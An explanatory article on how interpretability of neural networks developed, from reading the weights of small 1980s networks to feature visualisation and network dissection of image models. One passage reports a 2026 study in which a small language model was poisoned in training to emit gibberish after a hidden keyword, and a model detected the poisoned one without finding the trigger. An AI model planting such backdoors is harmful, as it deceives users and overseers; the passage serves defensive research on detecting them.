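# How understanding of neural network internals has changed from early networks to transformer language models

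## What is inside a neural network and what counts as understanding it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small calculations of the same kind. The input might be the brightness of every dot in a photograph, and the output a score for each kind of object the photograph could show. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a score for every word that could come next. The designers of a network decide how the calculations connect, but a training procedure sets the weights, the thousands or billions of numbers on which the result depends. It runs the network on examples, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller, and repeats. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that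 people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability researchers try to find out what the networks learned. They have done so since the 1980s, when a network might have a few dozen units, and now study the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### Units, activations and layers

The basic element of a network is the unit, or neuron. Hinton (1989) described units as simple processing elements that are joined by weighted connections and have activity levels that depend on the input they receive from other units. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a fixed function called the nonlinearity.

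A unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a weight of 1 on both computes the logical operation AND if its nonlinearity outputs 1 when the total is above a threshold of 1.5, and 0 otherwise. The total is 0 with both inputs off, 1 with one on, and 2 with both on, so the unit outputs 1 only when both are on. With a threshold of 0.5, the same weights compute OR. Most modern networks use nonlinearities with graded outputs, such as ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative total and otherwise the total itself. A unit's activation is the number it outputs on a given input. A layer is a group of units that work side by side on the same inputs, and the list of their outputs is also called an activation.

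Some tasks need more than one layer. Suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. No single threshold unit can do this, because if each input alone is enough to clear the threshold, both together will clear it too. A network can do it with an OR unit and an AND unit between the inputs and the output, if the output unit has a weight of 1 from the OR unit, a weight of −1 from the AND unit and a threshold of 0.5. Units in this middle position are called hidden units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) pointed out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network without them has no internal representation and tends to map similar inputs to similar outputs. A person chose what the two hidden units in this example do, but in a trained network their functions result from training, so anyone who wants to understand the network has to find out what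 they do.

### Four architectures

The multilayer networks of the 1980s used this arrangement with more units, organized into an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer. Signals ran only from input to output. These networks had from a handful to a few hundred units, and all the weights of the smaller ones fitted on a printed page.

A convolutional network is built for pictures. Its units are small detectors, each applied at every position in the image. A detector for vertical edges could cover a patch of three pixels by three, with weights of 1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right. Multiplying each pixel's brightness by its weight and adding the results gives 3 for a patch that is bright (1) on the left and dark (0) on the right, and 0 for a patch of uniform brightness. Later layers apply further detectors to the maps that earlier ones produce.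 AlexNet, which won the main image-recognition contest of 2012 by a wide margin, has about 650,000 units and 60 million weights. According to *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024), that win showed engineers how much performance they could gain if they accepted layers of internal variables that nobody had designed to be interpretable.

Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time. At each step, the network uses the same weights to combine the new item with its hidden state, which is the set of activations from the previous step. If a network assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "the dogs that chased the cat", its hidden state must have carried forward the information that the subject is plural, since the network has no other record of the earlier words. Hidden states grew from a few dozen numbers around 1990 to a few thousand in the late 2010s.

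The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the architecture of current language models. It keeps a separate vector (a list of numbers) for every position in the text, so later positions can draw on earlier ones directly. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of it that most interpretability work now follows. Take a text that ends in the word "Barack". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each one in a table. The row for "Barack" is its embedding, a vector with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every later layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

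stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP neurons

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query vector from the stream at "Barack" and a key vector from the stream at each position up to and including that one. It scores each key against the query by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that sum to one; with only two positions and scores of 2 and 0, the shares would be 0.88 and 0.12. The head also computes a third vector, the value, at each position. It mixes the values in those proportions and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream at "Barack". The head therefore calculates which positions to copy from separately from what to copy. Each head works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and a layer runs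 many heads in parallel.

The MLP neurons come next (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an old name for the 1980s design). They work on one position at a time, and each is the same sort of unit as the AND gate. It takes a weighted sum of all the stream's values at that position, applies the nonlinearity, and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream at "Barack" into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Apart from a rescaling step, the final stream is the embedding plus everything the layers added. Even if the layers added nothing, the embedding and unembedding would still give some prediction, and Elhage and colleagues found that this direct path often encodes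 common pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 such layers and a stream of 12,288 dimensions, with about 4.7 million MLP neurons and 175 billion weights in all. The newest models may depart from this plain stack of layers. The newsletter Latent Space described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as "lightly looped", meaning that it passes the stream through some layers more than once. However, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka was still speaking of architecture rumours that month.

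### Features and how networks code them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a vertical edge, a plural subject or a mention of Paris. In the simplest case, one unit's activation tracks the feature. More generally, a feature can be a direction in activation space, where each unit's activation is one coordinate, so a layer of two units gives a plane. If a feature lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (1, 2), its strength is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which can't be read from either unit alone. Directions matter especially in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. Individual MLP neurons do have some, because the nonlinearity acts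 on each of them separately. Barez and colleagues require that a feature match some property and also that changing its strength change the associated behaviour.

*Distributed Representations*, a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, distinguishes two ways a network can represent entities. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. A four-unit version of the chapter's example about apes and onions shows how learning about one entity can carry over to similar ones in a distributed representation. The first two units are on for every ape, the third only for chimpanzees and the fourth only for gorillas, so a chimpanzee is 1110 and a gorilla is 1101. The network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adding 0.25 to the weight from each active unit to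 an output unit for liking onions. The chimpanzee pattern then sends that output 0.75, and the gorilla pattern sends it 0.5, even though the network learned nothing about gorillas. With one unit per animal, the gorilla unit would send it nothing.

So a distributed code generalises by itself, and it needs few units, since four on-off units can form sixteen patterns. It can also be more precise. Hinton and colleagues calculated that, for a feature with six dimensions, doubling the radius of the zone each unit responds to makes the code 32 times as accurate, provided that few features are present at once. But a distributed code makes the network harder to interpret. If the first unit is on, some ape is present, but that unit alone doesn't show which one. Under the superposition hypothesis, larger networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

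### Why access to every weight is not enough

Anyone with a network's file can read every weight, compute any activation on any input, and change that activation at will, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) asked why such a complete description still does not feel like understanding. They argued that understanding requires something compact. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. No one has found such a list for Go, and any short list would leave out rules that matter. Image networks are also hard to compress. Engineers could not readily shrink the ones trained on ImageNet, the standard benchmark, below about 100,000 numbers, which is still too many for a person to make sense of. Much of what a capable system has to know consists of separate facts, such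 as that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that one in a famous song is red.

This is a good argument against expecting a short account of a whole network. It is weaker against expecting short answers to narrower questions, since how a model keeps track of an open bracket could have a short explanation even if its knowledge of balloons does not. Lillicrap and Kording also wrote that a sign of success would be a language in which people could build a powerful network directly, without training it.

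Something similar happened on a very small scale in 2026, with a language model doing the constructing. Researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small network in a single reply. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) then repeated the work at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. One of Astra's networks plays the arcade game Breakout, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two models, allowed to analyse the weights but not to run the network, each translated it back into an ordinary program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But Breakout can be played with a few rules, and nobody has such rules for recognising handwritten digits. On that task, the networks Astra wrote averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 82% for matching each image to the average picture of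 each digit and 97% for a trained network of the same shape.

Networks that came out of training were also much harder to read. Goworek and colleagues trained one to play Whac-A-Mole and gave Astra only the weights. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it thought the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player must also choose the "do nothing" action while standing there. Given two small language models, one of them poisoned throughout its training to produce gibberish after a certain keyword, Astra identified the poisoned one in all ten runs but never found the keyword. Some facts that seem to come from reading the weights can be guessed from the network's shape alone. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs already suggest a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard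 set of small photographs in ten classes.

In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr to identify what is missing from our understanding of neural networks. Marr separated a system's goal, the representations and algorithm it uses to reach that goal, and its physical or software implementation. The file of weights gives a network's implementation, and the training task gives at least its intended goal, but we lack an account of its representations and algorithm. Without some interpretation, we can say only that the representations are the vectors and the algorithm is whatever the network computes.

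### Four claims that evidence can support

Some claims about the inside of a network are stronger than others, and many disputes in the field start when people treat evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one. The Breakout network is small enough to show how these claims differ.

The weakest claim is that information is present. The positions of the bricks are present in the network's input layer, and a small classifier trained on those activations could recover them. A stronger claim is that the network uses the information. This is false for the bricks, since neither of the two models that decompiled the network found any connection from them to the choice of move. The ball's direction of travel is both present and used. To show that a trained network uses a piece of information, researchers normally have to switch off or alter the relevant activations and check whether the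 output changes. Barez and colleagues use this kind of intervention to distinguish causal methods from descriptive ones.

Knowing the algorithm also requires knowing the steps and how they connect. Goworek and colleagues report that in Astra's network, two first-layer units register the ball's direction and another four work out where it will come down, including after bounces. The second layer then sends the paddle there. For large models, such accounts usually cover only part of the computation from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, give the example of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to what came after it. By the strictest standard, an explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from the attended token to the output.

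The last claim, that one can predict what the network will do on new inputs, means little unless it specifies which inputs. The program recovered from Astra's network matches the network even on boards that could never occur in play. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a Breakout network with much smaller weights, whose units do not always switch fully on or off. Exact rules for that network hold only on boards that can occur in a real game.

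One can predict some of a network's behaviour without knowing the algorithm it uses. Turing (1950) wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Conversely, knowing the correct algorithm for one part of a network does not guarantee that one can predict what the whole network will do, because other parts may contribute to the same behaviour.

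### How the field got its name

Most of this work is now called "mechanistic interpretability". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term, and it first appeared in public in the Circuits thread, a series of articles on image networks that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency methods, which mark the parts of an input that matter most to an output. Members of the group then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. Elhage and colleagues defined the aim as reverse engineering, much as a programmer might try to recover readable source code from a finished program.

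Natural language processing researchers had been studying the internals of language networks since at least 2016 and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. The newer community, many of whose members came to the subject out of concern that AI might threaten human survival, published mostly on forums and blogs. The older community publicly complained that the newcomers were reinventing its tools, but later adopted their label, "mechanistic interpretability", partly because it had attracted students and grant money. By 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe identified four meanings in use: research into causal mechanisms, any research on a model's internals, whatever the newer community produced, and interpretability as a whole. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, returns to a definition close to the strictest of these, covering work on internals that supports causal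 claims with interventions. It also includes much research older than the term in the field's history, beginning with Hinton's 1986 study of learned representations.

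## Reading the weights and hidden units of small networks, 1986 to the 1990s

Backpropagation, the procedure that trains almost every modern network, works back from the output error through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter that error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, argued that it could give hidden units useful functions that no designer had chosen. To support this, they published weights from trained networks and explained what the hidden units had learned to do.

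### The symmetry detector

One of these networks decides whether a row of six on-off inputs reads the same in both directions. The row 101101 does, and 110001 doesn't. No single input is evidence for either answer, so the network needs hidden units, and it has two. Training took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows and ended with these weights:

| Input position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
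| Weight to hidden unit A | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Weight to hidden unit B | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

Inputs at mirror positions, such as 1 and 6, have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so for the row 101101, unit A receives 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0. The inputs to B cancel in the same way. Each hidden unit also has a negative bias, a constant added to its total, which keeps it off when its inputs cancel. The output unit has a bias of 6.4, so it turns on when both hidden units are off.

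For 110001, A receives 14.2 − 3.6 − 14.2 = −3.6, and B receives +3.6. B turns on, and its weight of −8.8 lowers the output unit's total from 6.4 to about −2.4, turning the output off. Since B's weights are A's with the signs reversed, any row whose weights don't cancel will turn on one of the two.

Only symmetrical rows cancel, because the sizes of the weights are in a ratio of roughly 1:2:4. In multiples of 3.6, the first three weights to A are 4, −1 and 2. The eight possible left halves of a row therefore give the totals −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each once. A right half subtracts what its mirror image would add on the left, so the two halves cancel only if they mirror each other. If the weights were all the same size (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1), the row 100010 would also cancel, and the network would wrongly classify it as symmetrical.

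This explanation is complete, since anyone can use it to work out the answer for all 64 rows by hand. It also suggests that the method would break down on longer rows. If the doubling continued, a row of 40 inputs would need a largest weight 524,288 times its smallest, and a small error in the large weights would swamp the small ones.

In their book chapter of the same year, Rumelhart and colleagues read several other small networks in this way. One task was parity, where the output should be on if an odd number of inputs are on. The trained networks solved it by counting. In the simplest version, one hidden unit comes on if at least one input is on, another if at least two are on, and so on. Their weights to the output alternate between +1 and −1, so the output receives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 when three inputs are on and 0 when four are on. A trained network with four inputs used a variant that counted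 the inputs that were off. The researchers had not thought of this solution, or of the one for symmetry, until they looked at the trained networks.

### Two family trees

Symmetry and parity have short mathematical definitions, so a network that computes them is more likely to have a short explanation. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on facts about people instead. The facts came from two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, gave 104 facts. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to turn on the output units for the right people, in this case Colin's two aunts.

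Every person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated who was Italian or who was old. The 24 person inputs fed six hidden units and the 12 relationship inputs fed another six. A central layer of 12 units combined the two groups and passed the result through six more units to the 24 outputs. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes and held out four.

He then looked at the weights from the 24 people to the six person units. Only one person input is on at a time, so these weights show how each unit responds to each person. One unit distinguished the English from the Italians. Another coded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same place in the other tree had very similar patterns. As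 a result, what the network learned about one carried over to the other. This is the same effect as with the apes and onions, except that here training produced the patterns.

None of the six units coded a person's sex, even though the network had to tell aunts from uncles. Hinton's explanation was that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, and one of the six relationship units did code the answer's sex. He expected that a word like "spouse", which leaves the sex of the answer open, would have made the network more likely to code the first person's sex.

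Hinton ran the procedure twice from different random weights. One network got all four held-out facts right and the other got three, though the letter by Rumelhart and colleagues mentions only the perfect score. Seven correct answers out of eight is not much evidence of generalisation. The wrong activations are more informative, because on every held-out fact the network also slightly activated the matching person in the other family, as one would expect if the two families shared a code.

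The features in this network are better established than its algorithm. Hinton described how a unit in the central layer could combine "this person is old" with "the answer is the same age" to produce "the answer is old", but he did not trace such inferences through the trained network. He had also made the weights easier to read by shrinking every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. This can also change how the network represents information. Hinton noted that the shrinking favours small weights so strongly that two units sometimes do what one could, each with weights half the size.

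### Averages over eighty hidden units

NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds, was too large to read this way. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, gave it 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. It took in seven letters at a time and had to output the sound of the middle one. The network they analysed had reached 95% accuracy on the 1,000 most common English words.

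Each letter in a word strongly activated about a fifth of the hidden units. A few units had an obvious function, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most contributed to several regularities. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore stopped trying to name the units. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as "k", they averaged the activations of all 80 hidden units over every case in the training words. Hierarchical clustering then joined the two most similar sets of averages into a group, then the next most similar, and so on until all 79 were in one tree. The tree's main division separated all the vowels from all the consonants.

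Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated this on networks trained from three different random starts. The weights were completely different, and the researchers could not match units by function across the networks, but the trees were nearly the same. Damage tests also showed that no single unit was essential. They concluded that the stable properties of such a network belong to groups of units, and they suggested that the same might be true of the brain.

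Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, examined a version of NETtalk that had a separate output unit for each sound. The original outputs coded each sound by how the mouth makes it, including the height of the tongue, so the network's training had included some phonetics. The new output layer removed that information. Rosenberg averaged the hidden activations for each of 48 sounds over 1,000 words the network had not seen in training. Vowels and consonants again formed separate clusters, except for two sounds that fell in the wrong cluster.

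The finer divisions were less consistent. In the original network, vowels grouped mainly by letter and consonants more by sound. Rosenberg found nearly the reverse, with vowels grouped by tongue position and consonants by their usual letter. Both results may be right, because the two networks had different output codes and the two analyses averaged over different things. But the difference makes it hard to call either tree *the* structure of NETtalk's knowledge.

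Rosenberg also used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that account for most of the variation in many measurements. For ten vowels, three factors covered 68% of the variation. He could use these factors to predict the textbook values for how far forward and how high the tongue is, with a correlation of 0.96 for each. The network seemed to have learned where vowels are formed in the mouth, although its only input was letters.

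He then counted how often each of the ten vowels is spelled with each letter in the dictionary, and ran the same analysis on the counts without the network. The spellings alone predicted how far forward the tongue is with a correlation of 0.95, and its height with 0.79. Similar vowels have similar spellings, so most of the map was already in the training data. The network's better result for height may mean that it combined information from several letters. This check is the best part of the study, because without it the clusters would have seemed to show much more about the network than they do. Today, a pattern in a language model's activations may also be a pattern in the text that any summary of the text would contain.

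### Following a sentence through a recurrent network

Clustering averages gives a static picture, but a recurrent network's state changes with every word. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) wanted to see those changes. He trained a network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word in sentences built from a vocabulary of 23 items, including "who" and the full stop. His grammar allowed clauses inside clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". The network failed when its training included complicated sentences from the start, but succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and raised the share of complicated ones in stages to 75%.

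The trained network correctly predicted verbs that agreed with their subjects, even when a clause with a different subject came in between. To find out how, Elman recorded all 70 activations after each word and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in activation space along which the recorded activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. It can therefore find features that no single unit represents.

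He compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy". The two sentences had different values along the second component from the first word through the identical clause "who boys chase". The values came together at the main verb, after which the number of the subject no longer matters. Components 1 and 11 showed the nesting of clauses. An embedded clause traced roughly the same path as a main clause, but in a different part of the space, and a clause embedded inside that one shifted the path again. The pattern became unreliable after about three levels.

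Principal component analysis ranks the components by how much the activations vary along them, but it does not show what they mean, so someone has to look through them for one that makes sense. Elman could do this because he had written the grammar and knew that the network had to represent number and nesting somewhere. He did not alter the second component to see whether the network would then choose the wrong verb. His evidence that the network used it is that the difference lasts exactly as long as the task requires. This is quite good evidence, but the same network also kept apart two successive clauses that it had no need to distinguish, so some of what shows up in a hidden state has no bearing on the task.

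Elman wrote that when people say a network has learned "implicit" rules, they are often only describing "our own failure to understand the mechanism". He hoped for new methods of analysis and a new vocabulary. Researchers still look for directions in activation space, but they should not expect a transformer to carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural through every word between the subject and the verb, because an attention head can retrieve it at the verb.

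### Turning networks into rules

Baron writes in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* that studies of internal representations had shown their value but applied only to particular domains, so researchers tried to extract knowledge in more general forms, such as the rules of an expert system. Extracting a rule from a single unit can be simple. For example, a unit with weights of 3, 2 and 2 from three on-off inputs and a threshold of 3.5 computes "at least two of the three", because no input alone reaches the threshold and any two together do. But the number of input combinations to check doubles with every added input, and someone still has to combine the rules for all the units into something readable.

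By 1995 there were enough methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to compare them in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. The tutorial *Understanding the data* lists the survey's criteria, which include whether a method analyses individual units and how good the resulting rules are. Rule quality includes accuracy, which is how often the rules give the correct answer, and fidelity, which is how often they give the same answer as the network, including when the network is wrong.

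*Understanding Time-Series Networks* describes TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to approximate a network. For a network trained to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, the tree predicted as accurately as the network did. The tree is therefore useful for forecasting, but it may not match the network closely, because two forecasters can be right equally often and still disagree on many days.

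Recurrent networks that read strings of symbols could be compared with a more exact target, the finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. For example, an automaton that rejects any string of 0s and 1s containing three 0s in a row needs four states: no 0 just read, one 0, two 0s, and rejected. If a network has learned to accept and reject the same strings, its activations might fall into groups that correspond to these states.

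Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, and Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, published methods for getting such automata out of trained networks. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, then tested how good the results were. In the "second-order" networks of these studies, each weight multiplies the product of a hidden activation and an input:

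new activation of unit i = g(sum over all j and k of W_ijk × S_j × I_k)

Here S_j is the current activation of hidden unit j, I_k is input unit k, and g is a nonlinearity that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Only one input unit is on for each symbol, so each symbol in effect has its own table of weights for moving the network from one state to the next, which is very close to how an automaton works.

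Omlin and Giles illustrated the extraction with a network of two hidden units that had learned to reject strings with three 0s in a row. The network's state is a point in a square, with one unit's activation on each axis. They divided each axis into three equal intervals and treated each of the nine resulting boxes as a possible state of the automaton. From the starting point in box 1, one of the two symbols kept the network in box 1 and the other moved it to box 2. They recorded both transitions, then tried both symbols from box 2, which led to boxes 3 and 4, and continued in this way. When a symbol led to a box they had already visited, they recorded the transition but explored no further along that path. The process ended when every visited box had a transition for both symbols, which happened before the network had reached all nine boxes. A box counts as accepting if the activation of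 the network's answer unit is above 0.5 there. Finally, a standard algorithm merged states that no further input could distinguish, which produced the smallest automaton for the language.

The method's weakness is its use of boxes. Eight hidden units with three intervals each give 6,561 boxes, though the search visits only a fraction of them. A box can also contain many different network states, and the search continues only from the first one it reaches. Different numbers of intervals produced different automata for the same network, and several of these classified every training string correctly.

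Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks on each of five sets of strings from a language defined by a random ten-state automaton, then extracted automata from the networks using two to ten intervals. They recommended choosing the smallest automaton that fitted all the training strings. For networks trained on 1,000 strings, this automaton misclassified 0.02% of new strings that were 1,000 symbols long, while the other automata that fitted the training strings misclassified 4.41% and the networks misclassified 4.59%. With 300 training strings, the smallest automaton's error rose to 12%, compared with 26% for the networks. With 100, both did badly, and on strings of up to 15 symbols the automaton had no advantage over the networks.

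The extracted rules were therefore often much more accurate than the network they came from. Omlin and Giles attributed the networks' errors on long strings to internal states that become less stable as a string gets longer. An automaton does not have this problem, because each step puts it exactly in one of its states. This makes it excellent for recovering the unknown language, but when it is used to predict what the network will do with a string of 1,000 symbols, it is wrong in nearly every case where the network makes an error. The rules' higher accuracy here reduces their fidelity, meaning how closely they match the network's behavior, and only fidelity is evidence about the network.

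Work on rule extraction continued for decades. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), Wang, Zhang and colleagues, including Giles, returned to second-order networks and cited credit scoring and medical diagnosis as areas where people need to validate a model before using it. The box method does not carry over to transformers, because a transformer keeps a vector for every position and so what it stores grows with the text. Even at a single position, dividing each of GPT-3's 12,288 residual stream dimensions into two intervals would give 2 to the power of 12,288 boxes.

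### Why inspection worked

Of the networks in this section, only the symmetry and parity networks have a full account of the steps from input to output. The extracted automata provide a nearly complete account for strings on which the network and automaton agree. Hinton identified important features in the family trees network but not the steps that combine them. For NETtalk and Elman's network, the evidence is a statistical description of the activations.

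Size explains part of this difference. Rosenberg wrote in 1987 that direct inspection becomes difficult or impossible with hundreds of hidden units, and AlexNet and GPT-3 have far more units than anyone could look at one by one. But NETtalk was hard to understand this way even though its 80 hidden units could be inspected quickly, because most of them had several functions at once.

The weights were also easier to interpret because the inputs had known meanings. Hinton could read a weight as "how this unit responds to Colin" because the input unit at the other end stood for Colin. This works only for the first layer of hidden units. Most weights in a deep network connect one hidden unit to another, and interpreting such a weight requires first finding out what the unit at one end does. In a transformer, the inputs are still recognisable words, but after the embedding, each layer reads from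 a stream that every earlier layer has added to.

The researchers' greatest advantage was probably that they had designed the tasks. They could test the symmetry network on every possible input, and they knew which properties to look for in the other networks, such as nationality, vowel height or whether a subject was singular or plural. Today's language models learn by predicting the next word, as Elman's network did, but nobody has a complete grammar of the text they learn from, or a list of all the facts and habits it contains. Researchers still compare pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, but they can no longer assume that they have thought of every property worth checking. Many therefore also still train small networks on tasks they design, and they have recovered complete algorithms from some of these networks, including small transformers.

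## Recording what makes single units respond

Researchers could not understand deep image networks by inspecting their weights, as Hinton had done with his family trees network, so they borrowed a procedure from neuroscience. They showed the network many inputs, recorded one unit's activation on each, and looked for what was common to the inputs that activated it most strongly.

### Finding an effective input or making one

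The simpler method needs only a dataset. A researcher runs every image or text through the network, sorts them by how strongly they activate the unit, and looks at the first ten or twenty, which are called the top-activating examples. If they all show wheels, the unit may be a wheel detector. But photographs of wheels usually show cars and roads too, so the researcher can't tell from the examples alone which of these the unit responds to.

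The other method, feature visualisation, makes an input from scratch. It starts with random noise, uses backpropagation to find how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. This procedure is called gradient ascent. In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The goal is the image

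x* = the x that maximises a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation on image x. The regulariser R(x) penalises images that are too extreme or too unlike photographs, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

For the vertical-edge detector with weights of 1, 0 and −1, the best image can be worked out by hand. Let R be the sum of the squared pixel values, with zero standing for mid-grey. The best value for each pixel is its weight divided by 2λ. With λ = 0.5, the left column is 1, the middle 0 and the right −1, so the image is a vertical edge, bright on the left and dark on the right. Without the penalty, the pixel values would grow without limit.

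A limit on size is not enough for units in deep layers. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that simple gradient ascent produces images full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly but never occur in photographs. They described three kinds of remedy. The first blurs the image or penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The second shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The third searches only among images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the second network.

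*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) applied both methods to a network with a billion weights, trained on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The researchers tested each unit as a face detector on 37,000 images, about a third of them faces. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Choosing the best of so many units inflates the result, but the best of 100,000 simple filters sampled from the training images reached only 74%. When the researchers removed images with faces from the training data, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%. The test images that most activated the original best unit showed faces, and so did the image synthesised to activate it. This is good evidence that a network can develop a face-sensitive unit without labels, though the unit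 was an unreliable detector that misclassified almost one image in five.

### From edges to objects

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus traced a unit's activation back to the part of a photograph that had caused it. They set all other activations in the unit's layer to zero and sent the remaining signal backwards through the network to the pixels. Where the network had kept only the largest of several neighbouring activations, they returned the signal to that activation's original position. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed that this is nearly the same as computing how each pixel affects the unit's activation.

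Units in the first layer responded to edges and colours, and those in the second to corners and simple combinations of edges. Units in the third layer responded to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to parts such as dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reports a similar progression, based on descriptions that paid workers wrote for each unit.

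These studies relied on people to say what the pictures had in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a measurement. They assembled a set of images in which people or software had marked the areas that show each of 1,197 concepts, from "red" and "striped" to "wheel", "dog" and "kitchen". For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions, and highlighted the areas above that level. They then compared the highlighted areas with the areas marked for each concept:

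overlap score = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in at least one of them

If a unit highlights 40 pixels and a dog covers 60, with 20 in common, together they cover 80 pixels and the score is 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score over the whole dataset was above 0.04.

They also asked people to check descriptions of the units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the work, give the number of units of each type that people found interpretable:

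| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colours and textures | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
| Parts and objects | 2 | 22 | 122 | 144 | 130 |
| Materials and scenes | 0 | 6 | 17 | 23 | 29 |

Colours and textures make up 96% of the interpretable units in the first layer and 18% in the last. Edges are missing from the table because the dataset has no label for them. The lack of an edge label is one reason people accepted only 37% of the automatic labels for interpretable units in the first layer, compared with 71% in the last.

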